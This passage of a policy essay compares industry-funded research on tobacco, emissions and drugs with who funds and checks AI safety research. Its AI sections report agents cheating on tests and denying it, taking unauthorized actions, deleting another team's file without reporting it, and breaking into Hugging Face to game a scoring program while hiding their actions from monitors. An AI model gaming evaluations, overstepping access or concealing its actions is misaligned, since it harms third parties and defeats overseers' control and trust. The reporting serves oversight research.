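The FDA passes much of its research money to the NIH, which manages the grants. FDA (2023) counted more than 425 projects in eleven years. The largest grants support university centers. According to FDA's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science (TCORS)*, seven of these centers share about $140 million over five years, or about $4 million each a year. Together they cost about 4% of the annual fees.

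NIH reviewers judge the proposals on scientific merit, and no tobacco company takes part. But the proposals must also fit the FDA's priorities, so the research is less independent of the regulator than of the industry. To its credit, the agency lists the effects of its own rules among the subjects it wants studied.

California put the University of California in charge of its program. The university has scientists from other states review proposals, since they aren't competing for the same money. The program has paid for a lot of work on a topic that a cigarette maker probably wouldn't choose, "thirdhand smoke", which is the residue that smoke leaves on walls and furniture.

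The Health Effects Institute is in a more delicate position because its sponsors pay voluntarily and could stop. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act called for research on the health effects of vehicle emissions, but neither the car makers nor the EPA trusted the other to do it. Since 1980 they have split the institute's core costs equally. Daniel Greenbaum, then the institute's president, explained its rules in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). Sponsors help set priorities in a five-year plan and approve board members, but they have no part in choosing research teams, overseeing the work or reviewing the results. One committee picks and supervises the studies, and a separate committee reviews the final reports. The institute publishes all results, whichever side they favor, and takes no position on policy.

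This is Greenbaum's account of an organization he ran, but the organization's published work supports it. One study exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart, a result car makers presumably welcomed. Three others covered 101 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe and linked even low levels of fine particles to harm.

### The Six Cities study and who may see the data

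The institute is best known for checking another group's study. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA used this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to justify a new limit on fine particles. Industry groups wanted the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality.

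According to Greenbaum, the EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis, and both research teams opened their files to the institute. The institute chose a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The group checked samples of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, reran the calculations, and got the 26% again. It then tested other explanations, such as differences between the cities in income, climate and medical care. The link with fine particles mostly remained, though it was stronger among people with less education, and sulfur dioxide was also associated with deaths.

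The result came out in 2000, too late to inform the limit the EPA had set three years earlier. But it was hard for either side to dismiss, because each had paid half the cost. The arrangement needs two sponsors who want opposite answers and can both afford to pay. It also let outsiders test the data without publishing people's medical histories, and the same approach would suit many companies' records.

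Fees from the tobacco industry pay for the federal Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) Study, which has followed Americans aged 12 and over since 2013. The contractor Westat runs it. Anyone, including tobacco companies, can download the public files, and researchers can apply for the more sensitive files and for blood and urine samples, the FDA explains. Freedman (2026) reports in *NIH Updates* that more than 50,000 people have taken part and that the data have led to over 1,000 publications. The FDA uses the results itself and cited them many times in its 2020 guidance on unauthorized e-cigarettes, according to its *Spotlight on Science*.

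### Politicians and the money

California's voters had tried to protect their tobacco program from the legislature by requiring that any change to Proposition 99 win a four-fifths vote and be consistent with its purposes. In the mid-1990s the governor and legislature moved money from the education and research accounts into medical care anyway. Health groups used the voters' wording to sue, and the courts ruled against the transfers. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz later estimated that the whole program was associated with 33,300 fewer deaths from heart disease by 1997, and that another 8,300 people would have lived if it had stayed as effective as it was before the cutbacks. Glantz had campaigned against the cuts, and estimates like this depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

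In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which dropped their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years and further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. The contract let each state spend the money however it liked, although many of its negotiators hoped the money would fund anti-smoking work and The Center Square describes the deal as designed to do so.

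Kentucky, where many farmers grew tobacco, shows what could happen. The state received a payment of $94.4 million, and LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports how it divides the money:

- agriculture: 50% × $94.4 million = $47.2 million
- early childhood: 25% × $94.4 million = $23.6 million
- health care: 25% × $94.4 million = $23.6 million
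- set aside for preventing or quitting tobacco use: $0, or 0%

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends that Kentucky spend $56.4 million a year on tobacco control. The state could have spent that much and still had $38 million left. Child care and helping tobacco farmers grow other crops are sensible uses of some of the money, but neither does much to help smokers who want to quit.

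Kentucky is an extreme case, though other states have not done much better. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put 3.5% of the companies' payments into tobacco control and 22.9% into covering budget shortfalls. For fiscal 2026, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* puts prevention spending at $728.6 million, compared with $7 billion in settlement income and $14.7 billion in tobacco taxes. The group's headline figure, in *Broken Promises to Our Children*, is 3.4% of that combined revenue. The share of settlement income spent on prevention is at most 10.4%, and lower if any state paid for prevention out of taxes.

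The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in keeping the companies in business, since the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales. Several states had sold their future payments to investors. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond.

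### A foundation with an off switch

The agreement that closed the industry's own research bodies also created the American Legacy Foundation, which renamed itself Truth Initiative in 2015. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general each chose two of its eleven directors, and those six chose the other five. The companies had no seats, but they had negotiated the agreement, and two of its clauses proved important.

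One term of the agreement barred the foundation from using its main fund for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. In 2001 the foundation ran a radio advertisement in which a man called the tobacco company Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Lorillard said the advertisement broke the agreement. The foundation won in Delaware's highest court in 2006, after years of paying legal bills.

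The other clause did more damage. The companies had to pay $250 million into the education fund in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. From 2004 they owed $300 million a year only if the manufacturers that had joined the settlement still held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Rivals outside the settlement didn't have its costs, so they could undercut the big brands, and their share soon passed 1%. The companies then stopped paying, as the settlement allowed. This was foreseeable from the incentives in 1998, and the states' negotiators either didn't foresee it or thought the clause was worth accepting to get a deal.

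The foundation survived because it had saved and invested much of the early money. It gave $15 million to the University of California, San Francisco, partly for the library that puts the industry's internal documents online. Its "truth" advertisements for teenagers may have done even more. Smoking among American students in the 8th, 10th and 12th grades fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and Matthew Farrelly and colleagues credited the campaign with 22% of the fall, or about 1.6 percentage points. They found that smoking fell more where more of the advertisements had aired. But one of those colleagues was the foundation's president, so the foundation was evaluating its own campaign, and the estimate deserves the same caution as a company's would.

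### What happened to federal tobacco research in 2025 and 2026

On April 1, 2025, the US health department announced mass layoffs that closed the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which was funded by ordinary taxes. It also sent layoff notices to 229 people at the FDA's tobacco center, which is funded by fees from the tobacco industry. According to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*, the department told a court in March 2026 that it had reversed the vast majority of the FDA notices, but the CDC office remained closed. Truth Initiative is not a neutral observer, because it has filed a brief against the layoffs.

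The fees were hard to divert because the law lets the FDA spend them only on tobacco regulation, and they remain available until spent. The government could slow the spending, but that saved taxpayers nothing. The figures below, in millions of dollars, compare the fiscal 2025 edition of the FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* with the previous year's.

| Use of the fees | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
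|---|---|---|---|
| Product review and research | 284.8 | 293.3 | +3% |
| Compliance and enforcement | 146.8 | 143.8 | −2% |
| Public education campaigns | 92.7 | 67.0 | −28% |
| All uses | 697.3 | 663.9 | −5% |

Most of the cut was to advertising. The FDA doesn't separate research from product review, so research spending could have fallen even though their combined total rose. Unspent fees grew from $279.2 million to $374 million, which the agency attributes to an effort to save money across the health department.

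The main research projects are still running. The PATH Study was collecting data for the 14th time in 2026, and in June the agency invited outsiders to FDA's *PATH Study Data User Workshop* (2026). Westat's contract lasts until January 2029, according to Find Trial's *National study on tobacco use and its health effects*. The number of university centers was falling before the layoffs, from 14 in the 2013 round to nine in 2018 and seven in 2023, according to the Rutgers Institute for Nicotine and Tobacco Studies' *Tobacco Center of Regulatory Science (TCORS)*. In July 2026 the NIH forecast another round, with awards in September 2028, just as five-year grants from September 2023 would run out. But the forecast, NIH's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science (TCORS) (Clinical Trial Optional)*, gives no amounts and is not a commitment to fund the centers.

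The government did cut other research. The Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Trump Budget Cuts Affect Anti-Smoking Programs*, summarizing *The New York Times*, reports that the NIH cancelled grants on tobacco use among gay and transgender youths, Black people and young people. The Examination reported in 2025 that the five-year contract for the national survey of teenagers' tobacco use had ended early. But the government did not stop funding tobacco research. Freedman reported that the National Cancer Institute's tobacco branch had 109 active grants in fiscal 2025, 31 of them new, worth $84.4 million in all.

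The CDC told states in April 2025 that they would not get their yearly tobacco money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The money arrived that October, but Georgia had already closed its prevention program in May. Congress then voted $246.5 million for the CDC's tobacco work in fiscal 2026. In April 2026, ACS CAN (2026), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, was still asking the agency to bring back the staff who would spend it.

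A dedicated fee seems to have protected the FDA's center better than a yearly vote of Congress protected the CDC's office. The center may also have fared better because tobacco companies need FDA staff to review their new products, which gave them an interest in keeping their regulator open.

### The foundation that Philip Morris International paid for

In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. That was nearly three times what the federal university centers now get. The foundation was to support research on quitting cigarettes or switching to less harmful products, and to help tobacco farmers find other crops. Under its published terms, it would run its own affairs without any influence from the company.

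Its founder, Derek Yach, had led the World Health Organization's early work on a global tobacco treaty and in 2001 had co-written an article called "Junking science to promote tobacco". Yach defended the foundation by saying that about a billion people smoked, research on helping them quit was badly underfunded, and nobody else was offering $80 million a year. He also thought its written safeguards made it quite different from the industry's earlier bodies.

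Few public health organizations agreed. Within weeks the World Health Organization urged governments and health bodies not to work with the foundation, and in January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would refuse its money. The critics' best argument was that the foundation could help Philip Morris International even if the company never interfered and every grantee was honest, because the company sold a device that heats tobacco without burning it and the foundation was set up to study such alternatives. Drug makers had similarly helped the honest scientists who counted irregular heartbeats.

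The foundation's early record also counted against it. In 2018 it spent more on communications (about $7.6 million) than on research grants ($6.5 million). In 2021 the *European Respiratory Journal* retracted a paper reporting that smokers were less likely to be diagnosed with Covid-19, because two authors had not disclosed ties to the industry. One of them worked with a Greek organization that had taken the foundation's money, an indirect tie of the kind that is easily left undisclosed.

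The pledge was also less firm than it had looked. In 2020 the company and the foundation agreed to cut it by more than half, and in 2023 they ended it with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation got a new head, Clifford Douglas, a lawyer who had spent decades fighting tobacco companies, and in 2024 it became Global Action to End Smoking. It now refuses industry money. Its remaining funds still came from Philip Morris International, so many researchers won't accept them. But the company can no longer threaten to withhold the next payment, which was probably its greatest source of influence. The arrangement would have been much easier to defend if the company had paid a lump sum in 2017 to a board it had no part in setting up.

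## Who does AI safety research today

The companies that build and sell advanced AI models pay for most of the safety research on their own models, and their own staff carry it out. The leading developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Outsiders help with much of the work, but often on terms the developer sets. Unlike cigarette makers, AI developers pay no levy to fund outside research.

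| Job | Who pays | Who runs it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| Testing before release | Developers, governments, donors | Developers, government institutes, invited groups | Mostly developers |
| Publishing research | Developers, universities and their funders | Company and university scientists | Whoever did the study |
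| Watching models in use | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| Comparing models | Startups, donors, governments | Outside groups | Outside groups |
| Investigating incidents | Developers, donors | Developers and groups they invite | Developers |

Developers also choose most of the research questions and judge most of the results, because they don't need approval from an American or European regulator before selling a new model.

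### Training and testing before release

A new model first learns to predict text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth. Outsiders can't do this further training on Claude or ChatGPT, because only the developer has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Many university researchers work on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and train further.

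Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such count depends on who qualifies as a safety worker, since an engineer who makes a model more reliable is arguably doing both safety and product work.

Before release, a developer's staff check, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. They usually publish a summary called a system card. Government institutes also test models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports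 that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorized actions online in another British evaluation.

The US government asks developers for early access to new models but doesn't require it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models, so outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good.

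Some developers also let private groups test models that aren't on sale. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By that account, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. Such access still depends on the developer's consent. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

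### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with help from an AI model, identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

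The companies wrote fewer papers but had more influence. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers and found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, while university papers averaged 22. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting the subject as a whole.

But they mostly studied models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. About 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioral problems such as persuasion and flattery. None covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots, although Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over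 teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots.

These counts are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where developers report much of their testing. Commercial incentives, which they blame for the gap, can't be the whole explanation, because the universities did only slightly better. They also blame a preoccupation with the risk that AI could escape human control. That criticism has looked weaker since July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into another company's systems.

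University research often has company ties as well. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. It found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. About nine in ten of the papers with company ties also had an author from outside industry. The study counted any company affiliation as a conflict of interest and didn't test whether these affiliations changed the results. Unlike journals in most sciences, the organization behind the field's main conferences doesn't require authors to declare such conflicts.

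### Watching models in use

Once a model is on sale, its developer holds nearly all the evidence about what it does. Strauss and colleagues list users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal performance measurements as examples of this evidence. Outside researchers rely on databases of incidents reported in the press and a few old or heavily summarized collections of chats.

These records contain private conversations, which is a good reason for a company to withhold them. The company also has a selfish reason, because the records could help people who sue it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics small samples, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. No public body can yet search AI companies' records the way the FDA searches insurers' records through Sentinel.

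Developers also have to monitor the agents they use internally. In October 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit group, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company expanded that monitoring.

### Comparing models

Outsiders have the most freedom when they compare models, because anyone who can buy access to a model can test it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, a startup that also sells AI security products, writes the tests, runs them and publishes the results. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data. IIHS can publish its crash test procedures in full because a carmaker that prepares for the test still has to build a stronger car, whereas a model might memorize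 the answers.

One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

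OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, while the company's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario could account for a gap of up to 4 percentage points between two models, far less than the 62-point gap between the lowest and highest rates.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded them in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the areas.

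| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
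| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

No company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. They also have the four lowest scores. These companies may be less careful than the others, or the experts may have had less evidence about their practices. Mistral complained that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several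 of the experts share its concerns. The experts' grades are informed opinions and deserve less confidence than a crash test rating, which others can check by repeating the test.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI ran its own investigation and invited in two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher.

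METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms and findings of three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, nearly six times what the engineers who exposed Volkswagen had to spend. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

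In return, OpenAI decided which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited that report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had over 100. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact, had been sharing an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Outsiders with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have found this out. The investigators still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

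METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR stood by its findings but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected its editing decisions. Depending on companies for future invitations puts a group under much the same pressure as a scientist who needs another grant.

A commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior.

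### Governments, foundations and insurers

The UK institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with far less, up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024. METR's free credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth 4% of that $10 million.

The UK institute also runs a grant fund, the Alignment Project, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The research can still be independent if OpenAI has no say over the projects or what the researchers publish.

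Foundations pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Donors to the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund, committed about $17 million to METR in 2024. Three foundations supported the research by Strauss and colleagues. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced $25 billion for health and for protecting society against risks from AI. But its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so it has more money to give when OpenAI does well.

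Insurers have no AI equivalent of IIHS. Some would prefer not to cover the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is trying something closer to the car insurers' approach. It raised $15 million in 2025 to sell insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. Its business is tiny compared with car insurance, and insurers have few past AI claims they can use to learn which safeguards reduce losses.

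### The White House accord and the laws in force

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the steps are voluntary, though the accord says it may make sense to make them law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation.

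In early December, the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each should have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold its first board review by then. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

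Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require an outside audit. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, is due to take effect in January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator for the most advanced models, but none of their bills has become law.

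The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which generally calls for independent outside evaluation. A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

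## Which AI safety work can be left to developers

Few laws specify which safety research AI developers may do on their own models and which others should do. Drug companies, carmakers and tobacco companies did some research on their own products that deserved trust and some that didn't. The answers to three questions explain much of the difference.

- Does the company lose by an unwelcome result? A carmaker that finds a weak cabin can strengthen it and sell a better car. DeNoble's rats threatened Philip Morris's whole business.
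- Can an outsider check the result from data the company must hand over? The FDA gets a record for every patient in a drug trial and can redo the analysis. NHTSA got GM's reports of stalling cars but relied on the labels GM had put on them.
- Is there an agreed measure? Under the IIHS rules, a head injury reading above 840 is poor, whoever made the car. The paper on Study 329 claimed success on four outcomes that were not in the trial's protocol.

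A developer can do safety work alone if it gains by finding a problem. If it would lose by finding one, it can still do the work under outside rules and checks, provided that the law requires it to hand over the data and an outside body sets the measure beforehand. If either condition can't be met, someone else should do the work.

A change in the law can change which safety work can be left to companies, as the 1962 drug law did. Drug companies still run their own trials, but doctors now have much better reason to believe the results.

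*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar procedure after comparing nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, company accounts and radio devices. It found that governments do more of the auditing themselves when the risks are uncertain, outsiders could get hurt, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. For AI, it proposed that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model. Private auditors could handle security, company governance and tests that need only ordinary access. But the study recorded who audits each industry without assessing whether the auditing works, so its proposal could copy an arrangement that has failed.

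### Seven kinds of work

| Work | Does bad news cost the developer? | Could outsiders check the data? | Agreed measure? | Nearest precedent | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making models reliable | Seldom | Partly | For some tasks | Carmakers' engineering | Developers |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | If a law required it | Not yet, but one is possible | Drug trials before approval | Developers, under outside rules |
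| Incident reports | Yes | If a law required raw records | Mostly | GM's ignition switch | Developers, under outside rules |
| Internal safeguards | Yes | On site | Partly | FDA inspections | Developers, under outside rules |
| Comparing models | Yes, except for the winner | Yes, by buying access | Each developer can pick its own | Antipsychotic trials, crash ratings | Others |
| Long-term effects on users | Yes | If a law required it | No | Vioxx, hormone therapy | Others |
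| Whether to release a model | Yes | Partly | No | Tobacco research, FDA approval | Others |

Customers stop using a model that invents facts or deletes the wrong files, so its developer has good reason to look for such faults. It has less reason to look for flattery, because many users like it and a company that removes it may lose business to one that doesn't. Only the developer can retrain the model to fix its faults. Developing methods for doing so can therefore be left to developers, but outsiders should check claims about how well these methods work.

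Incident reporting goes wrong when the company decides which events count, as GM did with its ignition switch. A better rule lists the events that a company must report, such as an agent entering a system without permission, and lets officials read the underlying records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an early example of what happens without such a rule. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users, and Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. The paper also quotes legal advice that companies avoid putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company that follows this advice has no records of those dangers to hand over, so the law has to require companies to keep records as well as file reports.

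Outsiders can check a developer's internal safeguards only with access to its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it. That goes further than California's law, but the developer still hires the auditor, just as drug companies pay the commercial ethics boards that review their trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes remedies that include standard contracts, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to audit the auditors. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and would probably gain business from the plan, but the remedies still make sense because they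 would restrict those same organizations.

Outsiders can compare models without help from developers, so there is little reason to let developers rank their own models. Outsiders should test the version that customers get. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mentions reports that Meta may have entered a specially tuned model in a public ranking and released a different one. IIHS avoids this problem by buying the cars it tests from dealers.

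Long-term harm to users is a bad subject to leave to developers, for the same reason that no company would have paid for the trial that stopped hormone therapy. Williams and Scurrell (2026) write in *The Watchtower Imperative* that a company's testers are mostly adults with technical jobs, who may not notice what a chatbot does to a lonely fourteen-year-old. Dependence on a chatbot also takes months to develop, so a test before release can't find it. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure such harms. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Participants broadly agreed that the field needs more studies of people, but they did not agree on which kinds give valid evidence. Outside researchers could try several methods if a law let them search developers' records, much as Sentinel searches insurers'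 files.

Developers should have less say over whether to release a model than over any other safety decision. A company that delays a release loses sales and perhaps its lead, while many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its customers. Technical measurements can't settle the decision either, since somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. The FDA makes that judgment for drugs. The EU's AI Act is weaker. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it lets the providers of most high-risk AI systems assess themselves and requires an outside body only for biometric identification. This resembles the self-certification of cars, except that car standards are backed by decades of crash data. Requiring approval before release would also delay useful models, as Peltzman argued it did for drugs, so it makes most sense for the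 few models that could do the most damage.

### One test for a dangerous ability

This section's example is whether a chatbot could help an untrained person produce a virus. An easy test is to give the model exam questions, and by 2025 the best models were beating experts on several biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people instead. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone tried five harmless laboratory tasks that together stood in for the steps of making a virus.

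Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (68.8%) than without it (55.3%), though chance could explain that gap (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

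Developers could lose from such a trial, since a large effect would mean delays or expensive safeguards. Much of the money for this trial came from two foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers set up. Company staff also helped with the design and operations, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. However, an advisory board authorized publication, and two of its ten members represented funders, one of them the Forum. Such a board is sensible because some results could help an attacker, but the industry's own body shouldn't have a seat on it.

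Outsiders can check much of the work. The researchers registered their plan before the participants started, and registered how they would analyze the results before anyone learned who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned the groups, the people judging the samples didn't know which group each came from, and the analysis code is public. The team lowered the passing mark for one task after the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group, so the change could not have been meant to favor either result.

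The measure is the weakest part, because no one has settled how much help to a novice is too much. The trial was also too small. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. That left them a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A 90% chance would have required about 440 people in each group, by the usual formula. A developer that wanted good news could quote only the main result, as *The Times* did with Peter Lee's 47 lung cancer patients. Hong and colleagues also reported the possible benefit, and warned against treating their result as a worst case.

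So developers can run the quick tests on each new model, if they file the test plan in advance and a government institute can read the full transcripts. A public body should decide how much help from a model counts as dangerous, and outsiders should occasionally run a large trial to check whether the quick tests predict anything. Developers have promised much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on having third parties repeat its evaluations, because the company commits to outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it.

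### The developers' case

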